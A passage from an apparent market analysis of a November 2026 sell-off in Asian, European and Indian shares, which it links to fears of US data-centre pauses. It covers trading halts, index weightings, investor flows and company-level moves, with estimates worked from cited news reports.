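| 6 November | 09:03 | more than −8% | −6.02% |

The KOSPI finished above the 8% threshold on four of the six days. That is weak evidence that halts calm investors, because the index might have rebounded from an 8% loss without them. Some halts clearly failed. On 28 July more than five hours of the session remained, but the index lost another 190 points and the exchange had to halt trading again the next day. In New York in March 2020, the S&P 500 closed below its 7% threshold on three of the four days when trading stopped.

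But the Korean figures don't show a strong magnet effect either. None of the six days ended near the 15% threshold. On Friday, the market fell 8% so quickly that a delayed adjustment to overnight news explains the drop better than investors rushing to sell before a halt.

### Samsung and SK Hynix

Seoul's market had fallen much further than Tokyo's at midday on Friday, but the difference was only 0.06 percentage points by the close. South Korea's two-day loss of almost 11% looks more exceptional, and two companies account for most of Friday's decline.

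Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix make memory chips, which hold the data that processors work on. Their most valuable product for AI is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. They also sell ordinary server memory and flash storage to data centres. On Friday, SK Hynix shares fell 10.44% to 1,132,000 won and Samsung shares fell 6.35% to 188,700 won. Much of the difference is probably because SK Hynix makes little besides memory, whereas Samsung also sells phones, televisions and home appliances.

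Memory makers are especially sensitive to a slowdown because their factories cost nearly as much to run when orders are weak as when they are strong. When supply is short, buyers bid up the price of every chip, and much of the increase is profit. If data centres opened later than planned, any shortage would ease, and memory makers could lose revenue on chips for phones and computers too.

Park reported that the two companies made up about 46% of the KOSPI's market value on Friday morning, down from 57.11% at their June peak. Park did not give separate weights, but share counts allow an estimate. Samsung has roughly 5.9 billion ordinary shares and SK Hynix roughly 0.7 billion, so at Thursday's closing prices Samsung accounted for about 57% of their combined value. That puts Samsung's weight at about 26% and SK Hynix's at about 20%. Multiplying each company's weight by its price change and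 by the KOSPI's Thursday close gives the index points lost.

| | Estimated weight | Price change | Points of the KOSPI's fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | 26% | −6.35% | about 89 |
| SK Hynix | 20% | −10.44% | about 112 |
| All other shares | 54% | about −4.2% | about 123 |
| KOSPI | 100% | −6.02% | 324 |

The two chipmakers therefore caused about 200 of the 324 points lost, or 62%. Nvidia, by comparison, caused about a seventh of the S&P 500's fall on Thursday. The Korean estimate is slightly low because the chipmakers' combined weight of 46% was measured after they had fallen further than the rest of the market. Using 47% instead would add only about four points.

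The other shares still fell by an average of about 4.2%, so concentration is only part of the explanation. Some of those companies also depend on the AI trade. Hyosung Heavy Industries, which makes electrical equipment for power grids, fell 11.95%, and SK Square, a holding company with a large stake in SK Hynix, fell 10.51% (윤, 2026, *'검은 금요일' 5000선 간신히 지킨 코스피⋯외국인 2.8조 '팔자'*). Financial shares also fell, with Woori Financial losing 1.72% and the brokerage group Korea Investment Holdings losing 17.34%.

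Korean chipmakers had problems of their own before the election. In October Lee Kyoung-min, an analyst at Daishin Securities, linked an earlier fall partly to a new server-memory design from the Chinese company CXMT (윤, 2026, *'검은 화요일' 코스피 6000선 사수⋯SK하이닉스 10% 급락*). By Friday morning Samsung and SK Hynix were together worth about 1.89 quadrillion won ($1.4 trillion), 54.6% below their record on 25 June, and most of that loss came before the vote.

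### Who sold and who bought

Foreign investors were the main net sellers on Friday. The table compares their trades that day with those on three earlier days of heavy losses. The sources are both of 윤's reports, Lee's report, and 성 (2026), *'반도체株 와르르' 코스피 4%대↓⋯코스닥 800선 탈환*. Figures are net purchases in trillions of won, with net sales shown as negative.

| Date | KOSPI | Foreign | Institutional | Household |
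|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | −4.58% | −3.33 | −0.12 | +3.34 |
| 13 October | −5.46% | −4.51 | +1.69 | +2.23 |
| 15 October | −7.57% | −3.60 | +1.69 | +1.29 |
| 6 November | −6.02% | −2.77 | +1.70 | +0.60 |

The rows do not add up to exactly zero because the exchange counts some investors, mainly other companies, separately.

Foreigners sold less on 6 November than on 13 October, although the index fell further. Households bought almost everything that foreigners sold on 6 August, but less than a quarter of it on 6 November. Four days are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that households had become less willing or less able to buy after each fall, and that Korean institutions provided most of the support on 6 November.

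Foreign selling was also small next to the loss in market value. At the values Park reported, the KOSPI companies lost roughly 270 trillion won on Friday, about a hundred times foreigners' net sales. Prices can fall that far on modest net sales if buyers lower their bids. The figures support the idea that global funds helped spread the fall, but they can't show how much of it the funds caused.

It is harder to establish how much borrowed money contributed to the fall. In August Lee Kyoung-min said investors had reduced their margin loans, which eased the pressure of forced sales, but a companion story to Lee's October report described renewed fears of such sales. Households still bought more shares than they sold on 6 November, even counting any forced sales. Forced selling may still have added to the fall at the opening, because Korean brokers usually sell a client's shares early in the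 session if the client hasn't topped up an account in time. Those sales often come a day or two after the loss that triggers them, so some of Friday's could have resulted from Thursday's fall.

The won weakened by 14.5 to 1,356.6 per dollar, after touching 1,362.2 during the day. 서울신문's *‘블루웨이브 여파’ 원달러 환율 14.5원↑…한 달 만에 1360원대 터치* (2026) linked the move to foreign share sales and a general retreat from risk. Foreigners who sell Korean shares receive won, and many then exchange them for dollars. The currency's fall of about 1% raised a dollar investor's loss on the KOSPI that day from 6.0% to about 7.0%. *KOSPI barely holds 5000, fails to regain momentum* (Park, 2026) reported that the won recovered most of its loss on Monday.

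### The official response

Finance Minister Lee Hyoung-il told a meeting of economic ministers on Friday that agencies would prepare measures and use them promptly if market swings went beyond what the economy justified. He said experts expected AI investment to continue and called Korea's economic fundamentals "more robust than ever". He did not announce any share purchases or new trading restrictions. Financial authorities had offered similar reassurance after an emergency meeting on 15 October, when they described that day's selling as excessive.

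Some analysts also thought prices had fallen too far. Lee Kyoung-min calculated that at 5,330 points, the KOSPI's companies would be valued at no more than their expected net assets, and he saw little to gain from selling below that level. The index closed about 5% below it on Friday, 6 November. But in October he had advised investors to hold or buy gradually once the KOSPI was below 6,000, and Friday's close was almost 16% below that.

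## Japan, Taiwan, China, Hong Kong and Australia

Tokyo fell almost as far as Seoul on Friday 6 November, and Taipei about three-quarters as far. The main indices in Hong Kong and Shanghai lost little more than 1%. Investors in all these cities woke to the same news from New York, but they had reacted very differently to the US election in the preceding days.

### Three sessions in Tokyo

Japan's stock market, closed on Tuesday for a public holiday, reopened on Wednesday 4 November as the US election results came in. The Nikkei 225 fell more than 4% at one point, according to Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end lower following volatile trading* (2026), and SoftBank Group lost nearly 10% (每日经济新闻, *日经225指数日内重挫4%，软银集团跌近10%*, 2026). News On Japan's *Tokyo Shares Tumble Wednesday Despite Strong Corporate Earnings* reported that bargain hunters began buying as the index neared 60,000 points, and it closed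 1.42% lower.

On Thursday the Nikkei lost another 1.79%, but the broader Topix index rose 1.16%. Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks mixed as investors shift from tech shares to other sectors* (2026) reported that investors sold chip shares over fears for data-centre construction and bought a wide range of others out of relief that the election was over. Investors on Wall Street had done much the same on Wednesday.

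By Friday investors were selling almost all Japanese stocks. The Nikkei closed at 57,434.77, down 5.96%, and the Topix lost 5.90%. Only 21 companies on the Prime Market, the exchange's top tier, rose, while 1,523 fell (News On Japan's *Japan Stocks Plunge Nearly 6% on Friday as Nikkei Loses 3,643 Points*). Analysts cited in Xinhua's *Japan's Nikkei posts 3rd-largest point drop on record as AI-linked stocks tumble* (2026) said that fear of an economic slowdown had spread the selling beyond technology. The third-place ranking overstates the drop's severity because the index is now so high. The two larger point drops, in October 1987 and August 2024, were 14.9% and 12.4%.

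### Price weighting in the Nikkei

Most large indices give a company weight according to its market value. The Nikkei uses share prices instead:

Nikkei 225 = sum of adjusted share prices ÷ divisor

The adjustments stop a share split from changing a company's influence, and the divisor prevents a jump when one company replaces another.

Suppose an index has two members. Company A has 100 million shares at ¥20,000 each, worth ¥2 trillion in total. Company B has 5 billion shares at ¥2,000 each, worth ¥10 trillion. If A falls 10% and B doesn't move, the index loses 9.1% if it is weighted by share price but 1.7% if it is weighted by market value.

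In the real Nikkei, several of the shares in A's position are part of the AI trade, including Advantest, which makes chip-testing machines, and Tokyo Electron, which makes chip-making equipment. The Topix weights companies by the market value of their freely traded shares, so banks and carmakers count for more than in the Nikkei. The table compares the two indices on the three days after the election and on two other days when AI shares fell. The extra figures come from Xinhua's *Japan's Nikkei suffers 3rd largest single-day point loss on AI, chip sell-off* (2026) and News On Japan's *Nikkei Plunges 1,633 Points on Wednesday as AI Stocks Tumble*.

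| Date | Nikkei 225 | Topix | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October | −4.90% | −2.38% | 2.52 |
| 4 November | −1.42% | −0.89% | 0.53 |
| 5 November | −1.79% | +1.16% | 2.95 |
| 6 November | −5.96% | −5.90% | 0.06 |
| 25 November | −2.78% | −0.50% | 2.28 |

Price weighting made a large difference on three of these days but almost none on Friday 6 November. The Topix fell as far as the Nikkei that day, so a few expensive chip shares can't explain the Nikkei's fall. They do explain much of its fall over the week, as it lost about 9.0% from Wednesday to Friday while the Topix lost about 5.7%.

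Bank stocks may partly explain why the Topix caught up on Friday. The yield on Japan's 10-year government bond fell by 0.12 percentage points to about 2.635% as investors bought bonds, and lower interest rates tend to squeeze banks' profits on loans. News On Japan's *Japan Stocks Face Volatile Week After Historic Selloff* listed banks among the sectors the selling spread to.

### The shares behind Tokyo's fall

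SoftBank, an investment group with large holdings in AI companies, fell as much as 15.8% on Friday and closed 10.6% lower. The memory maker Kioxia fell as much as 15.3% and closed 10.0% lower (김 (2026), in *"떨어지는 반도체주엔 날개가 없다"…TSMC·창신메모리도 '곡소리'*). Advantest was down more than 8% in the morning, according to Gulf News' *Global stock rout* (2026). News On Japan named SoftBank, Advantest and Tokyo Electron among the biggest drags on the Nikkei, along with Fast Retailing, which owns the clothing chain Uniqlo, and the recruitment company Recruit. Neither of the last two supplies data centres, but Fast Retailing has long been one of the Nikkei's most influential shares because of its high price.

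Some Japanese suppliers depend heavily on one American customer. Ibiden, which makes the substrates that connect a processor to its circuit board, got about 30% of its revenue in its last financial year from sales related to Nvidia, according to News On Japan's *Nikkei Falls 429 Points as Nvidia Turmoil Rattles Tokyo Stocks*. Makers of cable and power equipment are also exposed. The non-ferrous metals sector, which includes the cable makers Fujikura and Furukawa Electric, was among the notable losers on 15 October. On 6 November, the steepest reported sector falls were in food (10.02%) and in oil and coal products (8.38%).

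Orders had not yet weakened everywhere. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which builds gas turbines for power stations, raised its full-year profit forecast by 15.8% that Friday.

### Japanese shares with other news

Much of the fall in food companies' shares had nothing to do with AI, so it is weaker evidence that investors were selling everything than it first appears. The Tokyo exchange classes Japan Tobacco as a food company. Early on Friday, about eight hours before trading began, Nippon.com's *(Update) Japan Tobacco's Assets to Be Placed under Russian Management* (2026) reported that Russia was taking control of the company's assets there. Russia accounted for about a quarter of Japan Tobacco's forecast operating profit for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Japan Tobacco Shares Close Limit Down After Russian Orders Cover Seven Units* (2026).

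Japan Tobacco's shares fell 19.3%, their largest one-day loss, according to Lenta.ru's *Акции лишившейся права управлять российскими активами компании рухнули* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. The fall of about ¥1,500, to ¥6,269, was the most that Tokyo's rules allow in a day for a share at that price. If Japan Tobacco made up a third of the food index, it accounted for 6.4 percentage points of the index's fall, and the other food companies fell by about 5.4%, slightly less than the market. This doesn't change the wider conclusion, because Japan Tobacco is probably only around 1% of the Topix and so can explain only about 0.2 points of its 5.9% fall.

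Toyota and Nintendo had both reported results on Thursday. Toyota's shares fell sharply, but other large Japanese carmakers fell too, so the general sell-off was probably at least as important as its results. Toyota's half-year net profit had risen 26.1%, and the company had raised its full-year profit forecast by nearly 10%, although it cut its revenue forecast slightly. Kageyama linked Toyota's fall to lacklustre profits and Nintendo's to the market. Sony, which had reported booming results helped by a Spider-Man film, fell only slightly.

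The yen barely moved. It strengthened at first as investors looked for safety, then lost most of the gain and traded at about ¥157.95 to the dollar at 5 p.m. In August 2024, a rapid rise in the yen had worsened Tokyo's crash by hurting exporters and pushing investors who had borrowed yen to sell assets and repay their loans. The steady currency suggests that neither effect was a major cause in November 2026.

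### Taiwan's opening plunge

Taiwan's market was already falling before the US election. By Monday 2 November, foreign investors had been net sellers for three days, with net sales of about NT$254.8 billion, while Taiwanese investment trusts had bought for 15 days in a row (黃 (2026), in *台股收跌291點 外資「連3賣」今再倒735億 投信「連15買」逆勢護盤*). The development minister, Yeh Chun-hsien, said that day that worries about AI spending would affect shares only briefly, and that hardware makers had orders through 2027 (EconoTimes' *Taiwan's Taiex Falls 0.65% as Minister Sees Brief AI Market Impact* (2026)). Those orders did little to ease concerns about the election, because the pauses under discussion mainly threatened projects for 2028.

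Taiwan's main index, the Taiex, had dropped 4.4% by Wednesday's close. It lost 3.20% on Thursday, before New York's crash (EconoTimes' *Taiwan Shares Lose 1,374 Points to Close at 41,574.72* (2026)). On Friday it fell 8.99% just after the opening, its largest intraday point drop on record. By then Seoul had halted and resumed trading.

The Taiex recovered half of that loss and closed on Friday at 39,701.64, down 4.51%. Turnover rose by about a third from Thursday, to NT$1.25 trillion (EconoTimes' *Taiwan Shares Fall 4.51% as Turnover Reaches NT$1.25 Trillion* (2026)). The closing loss of 1,873 points was much smaller than the 2,953 points lost on 17 July, a record at the time, according to 中央社's *台股重挫2953點寫多項紀錄 外資、自營商賣超登新高* (2026). Over the week, the Taiex lost 12.18%, its largest weekly fall since 2001, and President Lai Ching-te asked the public not to panic.

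TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, fell 9.82% at the opening and closed down 4.69%. Taiwanese shares may fall by at most 10% in a day. 김 described TSMC as close to that limit, while 이데일리's *대만 자취안지수 9% 급락…TSMC·미디어텍 하한가* (2026) reported that TSMC and the chip designer MediaTek had both reached it. The percentages imply that TSMC had closed at NT$2,240 on Thursday. Shares at that price move in steps of NT$5, so the lowest permitted price was NT$2,020, a fall of 9.82%, which means TSMC had reached the limit.

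By a common rule of thumb, each NT$1 change in TSMC's share price moves the Taiex by about eight points. By that rule, TSMC made up about 43% of the index on Thursday evening and accounted for about 840 of the 1,873 points lost on Friday, or 45%. TSMC's large weight did little to deepen the fall, because the other shares together fell almost as much, by about 4.4%.

Foreign funds had sold more than $45 billion of Taiwanese shares since the start of October, according to Bloomberg figures that 김 cited. That is close to $2 billion a session. The election could have caused only the last part of the selling.

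### Hong Kong and mainland China

Hong Kong's Hang Seng index rose 877 points, or about 3.7%, on Thursday, led by internet companies such as NetEase, Alibaba and Tencent. Overnight futures then fell about 1.6% (每日经济新闻's *恒生指数主连夜盘收跌1.58%，恒生科技指数主连夜盘收跌2.18%* (2026)). On Friday the index closed 1.27% lower at 24,481.86, and the Hang Seng Tech index lost 1.83% (东方财富网's *11月6日港股收盘* (2026)). The Hang Seng still gained more than 2% over the two days, while Seoul lost 11%.

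In mainland China the Shanghai Composite lost 1.10%. The STAR 50, an index of technology companies in Shanghai, fell 2.60%, and the memory maker CXMT fell 4.98%.

The usual explanation is that China has fewer suppliers to US data centres. Those it does have fell about as hard as suppliers elsewhere. In Hong Kong, Innolight, whose optical modules carry data between servers, and the circuit-board maker Victory Giant each lost nearly 9%. The fibre-optics company YOFC fell 10.46%, 金融界 reported. Weichai Power, which makes large engines for backup generators, was among the worst performers in the Hang Seng.

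These companies have little weight in the main index. Alibaba, down nearly 4%, and Tencent, down 2.46%, have far more. If each was near the Hang Seng's 8% weight limit for a single company, together they lowered the index by about 0.5 percentage points. Like Amazon and Microsoft, they buy computing power for their own services and fell much less than the suppliers.

Domestic demand protected some sectors. Shares in the sportswear company Li Ning rose more than 5%, and brewers and home-appliance makers also gained. The clearest example was the electricity producer Huaneng Power, whose customers are mostly in China. Its shares rose 3.4% on Friday, although fears of data-centre pauses had pushed down Vistra's shares in New York.

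It protected AI companies much less. Zhipu and MiniMax, which develop AI models in China, fell more than 10% and more than 8% respectively (每日经济新闻's *香港恒生指数收跌1.27% 恒生科技指数跌1.83%* (2026)). Neither would lose orders from a building pause in Texas, so investors seem to have marked down the value of AI businesses in general. The contract chipmaker Hua Hong, which sells mainly to Chinese customers, rose more than 4%, as 东方财富网 reported, but its larger rival SMIC fell.

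The nationality of investors is a weaker explanation. Hong Kong is fully open to global funds but fell only slightly further than Shanghai, where they could not have sold much because China limits foreign access and local investors own nearly all mainland shares. Mainland investors did not support Hong Kong prices on Thursday either; they sold a net HK$21.3 billion of shares there.

Official support may have helped in Shanghai. On 3 November Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, promised to keep the stock, bond and currency markets stable. Mainland bank and insurance shares rose at Friday's opening, which may have been because of that promise or because investors wanted safer shares. Bank shares did not protect investors in Tokyo, so a large banking sector does not by itself keep an index steady.

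### Australia

Sydney opens an hour before Tokyo in November, so it was the first of these markets to respond to New York's close. By early afternoon there, the S&P/ASX 200 was down 1.0% at 8,973.00. Banks and miners account for about half of the index, and technology companies normally make up only about 3%, so a 10% fall in every technology stock would have lowered the index by only 0.3 percentage points.

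Their weight explains why Australia had little to lose directly from a data-centre pause, but the index could still fall. Most of a 1% fall must have come from outside technology, and gold and other metal producers were falling in Hong Kong that day. Iron ore, Australia's largest export, depends far more on Chinese steelmaking than on American data centres, but copper miners sell a metal that data centres and power grids need.

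### Falls compared with dependence on chips

The last column gives the approximate share of each index in companies that make chips or chipmaking equipment. Park reported the Korean figure, which is for Samsung and SK Hynix. The others are rough estimates based on the usual make-up of the indices, accurate enough to rank the markets but not to measure small differences.

| Index | 6 November | 5 and 6 November together | Weight of chip companies |
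|---|---|---|---|
| KOSPI (South Korea) | −6.02% | −10.98% | about 46% in two companies |
| Nikkei 225 (Japan) | −5.96% | −7.6% | 20–30% |
| Topix (Japan) | −5.90% | −4.8% | 5–10% |
| Taiex (Taiwan) | −4.51% | −7.6% | over 40% in TSMC alone |
| Hang Seng (Hong Kong) | −1.27% | about +2.3% | under 5% |
| Shanghai Composite (China) | −1.10% | | around 10% |
| S&P/ASX 200 (Australia) | −1.0%, early afternoon | | close to zero |

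On Friday alone, the size of each market's fall matched its exposure to chips poorly. The Topix has a fraction of Taiwan's exposure but fell further. Over two days, the order makes more sense. South Korea fell most, followed by Taiwan and the Nikkei, which were level, and then the Topix, while Hong Kong rose.

Chip companies account for only part of the difference between these markets. On Friday, shares other than the two big chipmakers fell about 4.2% in Seoul, and shares other than TSMC fell about 4.4% in Taipei. If those shares had fallen only 1%, the KOSPI would have lost about 4.3% and the Taiex about 2.6%. Selling may have been broader because investors had more gains to protect. Gulf News noted that the KOSPI had more than doubled between the end of December and mid-June. It had since lost much of that gain, but many holders could still sell at a profit. Forced selling by investors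 who had borrowed may also have contributed.

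## London, Frankfurt and Paris

European shares fell much less than those in Seoul and Tokyo on Friday 6 November, and London's FTSE 100 closed 1.01% lower. European investors had already traded through the first two hours of Thursday's crash in New York. On Friday their markets were still open when US technology shares began to recover.

### Thursday's session

European markets rose early on Thursday 5 November. Germany's DAX, an index of 40 large companies, reached a record 26,692 points, according to Knauth (2026), in *Börse*. It closed about 1.4% below that peak, at 26,325. The news agency dpa-AFX reported in *European Markets Pare Early Gains, Close On Weak Note; Tech Stocks Tumble* (2026) that technology and financial shares had fallen sharply.

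European investors had time to react to much of the bad news from New York. Roughly two-thirds of New York's loss that day came in the first hour of trading, and London stayed open for another hour after that. But the selling hadn't yet spread far beyond technology and finance. Judging by the weekly loss it later recorded, the FTSE 100 was still up about 0.5% for the week on Thursday evening.

Early on Friday, Europe's technology sector was down 4.9% for the week, according to *欧洲股市收盘综述* (Sina Finance, 2026). It lost only 0.2% over Friday as a whole, based on Reuters figures reported in *European stocks fall amid growing concerns over artificial intelligence* (Alzuhairi, 2026). Most of the weekly loss therefore either came before Friday or was recovered during the day.

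### Friday's fall and recovery

The closing levels in the table come from 张 (2026), *伦敦股市6日下跌*, Knauth and Alzuhairi. The STOXX Europe 600 covers 600 companies across the continent, and the MDAX covers medium-sized German companies.

| Index | Change at the day's low | Change at the close | Closing level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTSE 100 | −2.4% | −1.01% | 10,673.94 |
| DAX | at least −2.4% | −1.92% | 25,820.36 |
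| MDAX | | −0.81% | 30,642.23 |
| CAC 40 (France) | | −0.81% | 8,139.00 |
| STOXX Europe 600 | | about −1% | 648.33 |

London's FTSE 100 fell throughout the morning. Its loss reached 2% at 10:48 GMT, according to 东方财富网's *英国富时100指数日内跌幅达2%* (2026), and 2.2% at 11:43, according to EconoTimes' *FTSE 100 Falls 1.01% as Reports Cite AI Spending Worries* (2026). In *FTSE 100 Down 2.3% On Widespread Selling* (2026), dpa-AFX put the loss at 2.3% and said the index was at a four-week low. The index fell as low as 10,528.07, down 255 points, but regained 146 of those points (57%) by the close.

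At 11:43 the index was 13 points above its low for the day, so nearly all of the recovery came later. New York opened at 14:30, and when European trading ended two hours later the Nasdaq 100 was up about 2%. That fits a recovery led by New York, although London may have started to recover before New York opened. US index futures trade throughout the European morning, and traders could have bought London shares as soon as those futures rose.

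The US jobs report also came out in that window, at 13:30. Employers had added 165,000 jobs in October, and the government revised its August and September figures upwards. The report's effect on shares is hard to judge, because it made a recession look less likely but also strengthened expectations that the US Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in December.

Many headlines described a sharp fall in London, but most of them date from the morning. *FTSE 100 Live* (Norman and Armstrong, 2026), a live blog that City AM last updated at 08:14, reported that stocks were sinking as the "tech rout" deepened. That description fits a loss of 2.4% but not the loss at the close, because the FTSE 100 falls by 1% several times in most years and this fall was less than a quarter of the S&P 500's the day before.

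### Inside the FTSE 100

Most of London's biggest losers had little to do with data centres. According to 张, the five steepest falls were in the telecoms companies BT (6.38%) and Airtel Africa (4.01%), the insurer Hiscox (3.38%), the accounting-software company Sage (3.20%) and the cigarette maker British American Tobacco (3.18%).

Hiscox's fall is the easiest to explain. JPMorgan had downgraded German reinsurers, which insure other insurers, and Hiscox also has a reinsurance business. One possible cause of British American Tobacco's fall is Russia's move that day to take control of Japan Tobacco's Russian assets. That could have made investors nervous about the whole industry, but British American Tobacco had sold its Russian business in 2023 and no longer had factories there.

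BT's 6% fall in a day is harder to explain. It was too large to be just part of the market's 1% fall, and market reports that day gave no company-specific reason. US bond yields rose on Friday, which tends to hurt shares held for their dividends, including telecoms and tobacco, but this effect seems too weak to explain BT's fall. Sage could suffer if AI lets customers replace accounting software, but that is almost the opposite of the worry about data-centre pauses.

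Based on their usual weights in the FTSE 100, these five companies accounted for only about 20 of the 109 points the index lost. British American Tobacco, which normally makes up about 3.5% of the index, took off about 12 points. The other four, including BT at well under 1%, took off about 8 points together.

Oil explains a similar amount. Energy shares fell 1.6% because oil had become cheaper, RYT9 reported. Shell and BP together make up roughly a tenth of the index, so that decline took about 17 points off it. Cheaper fuel helps airlines, which may be why British Airways' owner, International Airlines Group, rose 1.52%.

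This leaves around 70 points, or two-thirds of the fall, spread over the rest of the index. Precious-metal miners were the only sector to rise. Drug makers fell about 0.6% and makers of personal goods about 1.7%, even though investors often buy both for safety. The crash in New York is the most likely cause of such broad selling. Few companies in the index stood to lose orders, so the crash spread mainly by making investors more cautious.

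Scottish Mortgage, a fund that owns many technology shares, rose 2.51% on Friday, the day after the crash. Investors had already been able to mark the fund's shares down on Thursday afternoon, and by Friday's close they could take account of the rebound in New York, where the Nasdaq 100 was up 2% at that hour.

### Why Frankfurt fell further

The DAX lost almost twice as much as the FTSE 100. Insurance may help explain the gap, because it was Europe's weakest sector on Friday, falling 2.6%. Alzuhairi reported that shares in Munich Re and Hannover Re, both DAX members, fell 4.4% and 4.3%, and that shares in Switzerland's Swiss Re fell 4.6% despite higher profits.

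Munich Re and Hannover Re are too small to explain most of the DAX's 0.91-point gap with London. If Munich Re makes up 4–5% of the index and Hannover Re about 1%, they took roughly 0.24 percentage points off it, about a quarter of the gap. Allianz, a much larger insurer, could have taken off a similar amount if it fell in line with the sector, but falling insurers would have lowered London's index too.

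Dependence on AI does not explain Friday's gap either. German indices contain more technology and industrial companies than British ones, but Europe's technology sector hardly fell that day. The MDAX lost less than half as much as the DAX, so the losses were concentrated in Germany's largest companies. Their shares are the easiest German ones for a global fund to sell quickly. They had also just reached a record, so investors had profits to protect before the weekend.

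Much of the gap appears to have opened late, judging by the intraday figures. Knauth reported that the DAX was at times more than 1,000 points below Thursday's record, so its low was at least 2.4% below Thursday's close. London's low was also 2.4% down. If the DAX went only slightly past the 1,000-point mark, the two markets fell by about the same amount at their worst, and London then recovered more. A downgrade of reinsurers could explain part of the DAX's weaker recovery, because a rise in US chip shares would not reverse the downgrade's effect.

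Frankfurt also fell further on two later days when investors sold AI shares. The table uses figures from Haberler's *Yapay zeka endişesi Avrupa borsalarını vurdu; Stoxx Europe 600 yüzde 2 düştü* (2026), RYT9 and now財經's *歐股收市轉跌1.06% 汽車股逆市升*.

| Date | FTSE 100 | DAX | CAC 40 | STOXX Europe 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November | −1.01% | −1.92% | −0.81% | about −1% |
| 20 November | −1.02% | −2.60% | | −2.0% |
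| 25 November | −0.38% | −1.26% | −0.75% | −1.06% |

The pattern over these three days suggests that the DAX is usually more sensitive to this kind of selling, and that the reinsurers widened the gap on 6 November rather than causing it. But three days is a small sample, and new US tariffs on EU goods also hurt German exporters on 25 November. Paris doesn't follow Frankfurt closely. It fell less than London on 6 November, even though its index includes two important suppliers to data centres.

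### Chip-equipment and electrical companies

Europe has few companies that design or make AI processors, but several that supply the factories and buildings around them.

- ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are among its customers, so a data-centre pause would hurt it only if they built fewer factories.
- Infineon, in Germany, makes chips that control electric power. AI servers need many of them, but carmakers are still its largest customers.
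- Siemens Energy, also in Germany, makes gas turbines and grid equipment.
- Schneider Electric and Legrand, in France, make switchgear, power distribution and cooling equipment. Data centres provide roughly a quarter of their business.

Siemens Energy and Hochtief rose on Friday while the DAX fell, according to *Dax lässt deutlich nach* (2026). Hochtief is a German builder whose American subsidiary, Turner, is one of the main contractors for US data centres. If investors had been selling European companies mainly because they feared pauses in Texas or Georgia, these two should have been among the first to fall. Buyers may have thought that earlier falls had gone too far. Siemens Energy may also have benefited when Mitsubishi Heavy, a rival turbine maker, raised its profit forecast that day. Rolls-Royce, which sells backup generators to data centres, gained 1.74% in London, but it earns most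 of its money from aircraft engines.

Europe's technology sector fell only 0.2% on Friday, so ASML, which makes up perhaps 40% of it, can't have fallen far unless other technology shares rose strongly. A 5% fall in ASML's shares would have taken 2 percentage points off the sector, and the other companies would have had to rise by an average of 3% to keep the sector's loss to 0.2%.

The same reasoning applies to Schneider Electric, which makes up about 8% of the CAC 40. Vertiv, its American competitor, had lost 13% on Wednesday. If Schneider had fallen as much on Friday, that alone would have lowered the CAC 40 by about 1.0%, more than the index lost that day. Legrand has a much smaller weight, so the index's move is weak evidence of how its shares performed.

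The chip companies fell much more on 25 November. ASML lost 5.8% and Infineon 6.5%, now財經 reported, while two other Dutch chip-equipment makers, ASM International and BE Semiconductor, lost 7.8% and 5.6%. ASML and Infineon were the worst performers in the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of 50 large euro-area companies, according to trend's *Leitbörsen Europas schließen mit starkem Minus* (2026).

Trading hours explain much of the difference. When European markets closed on 25 November, the Nasdaq 100 was down more than 4%, whereas at the close on Friday 6 November it was up 2%. European chip shares follow American ones closely, so their closing prices on 6 November reflected a rebound. Those prices alone understate how much the AI sell-off had affected these companies over the week.

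### Conflicting explanations

Most European market reports blamed the sell-off on the Democrats' victory. RYT9 reported worries that it would lead to stricter regulation of AI, slower construction of data centres, and smaller investment budgets at the large cloud companies. Euronews' *Europäische Börsen rutschen nach massivem US-Chip-Abverkauf seit 2020 ab* (2026) also reported that investors expected tighter rules for data centres after the Democratic gains.

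dpa-AFX gave two different accounts on the same day. In *European Shares Slide As AI Spending Worries Mount* (2026) it blamed the Democrats' "sweeping wins". In *European Stocks Tumble On AI Regulation Fears* (2026) it blamed fears of tighter AI regulation "by the Trump administration".

The evidence favours the first account. Shares in data-centre suppliers began to fall steeply on Wednesday, when the election results came in, and the new governors had promised the pauses that investors feared. wallstreetONLINE's *Dax fällt wegen KI-Panik vom Rekord zurück* (2026) carried a headline saying that President Trump blamed the winners of the election for the losses. He had a political motive to blame them, so his statement is poor evidence of what caused the crash. But it would have been a strange claim to make if his own administration had just alarmed investors with plans for stricter rules.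 The second account may be a mistake about which politicians wanted the restrictions.

A pause was much more likely to come from state governors than from Congress, so even the majority view put too much weight on Washington. Sina Finance stressed the Democrats' control of Congress, and Timo Emden, an analyst at the broker CapTrader, told dpa that investors now feared Washington would choke off the AI boom.

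Investors were also reacting to what might happen, since no large technology company had announced a spending cut because of the election. EconoTimes made the same point in its account of the London session. Dan Coatsworth, head of markets at the investment platform AJ Bell, described the risk more modestly than most headlines did, as the AI story "moving to a lower gear".

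## India: steady indices and falling data-centre suppliers

India's main share indices rose about 2% on Friday 6 November, while markets in London, Frankfurt and Paris fell. Several Indian suppliers to data centres lost 5%, the daily limit the exchanges set for falls in those shares. The indices were steady only in early trading. The table shows how they moved during the session, using figures from Firoz (2026), in *Indian stocks rise despite Wall Street's AI-led sell-off*, Business Today's *Nifty, Sensex escape Wall Street, Asia rout* (2026), Deccan Chronicle's *Sensex Rallies 444 Points, Nifty Gains 81 Points In Volatile Trade* (2026) and Business Standard's *Street basks in Diwali glow* (2026).

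| Local time | Sensex | Change | Nifty 50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 79,413.66 | +0.13% | 24,538.20 | +0.01% |
| Early trading | 79,460.30 | +0.19% | 24,516.10 | −0.08% |
| By 10:25 | 79,760.10 | +0.57% | 24,612.85 | +0.31% |
| Close | 81,028.02 | +2.17% | 25,030.35 | +2.01% |

Private-sector banks led the rise. ICICI Bank gained 4.75%, and because it normally makes up 8–9% of the Nifty, it added about 0.4 percentage points to the index. The vehicle maker Mahindra & Mahindra, which had reported a 25% rise in quarterly profit the day before, gained 5.11%. Only four of the Nifty's 50 companies ended lower.

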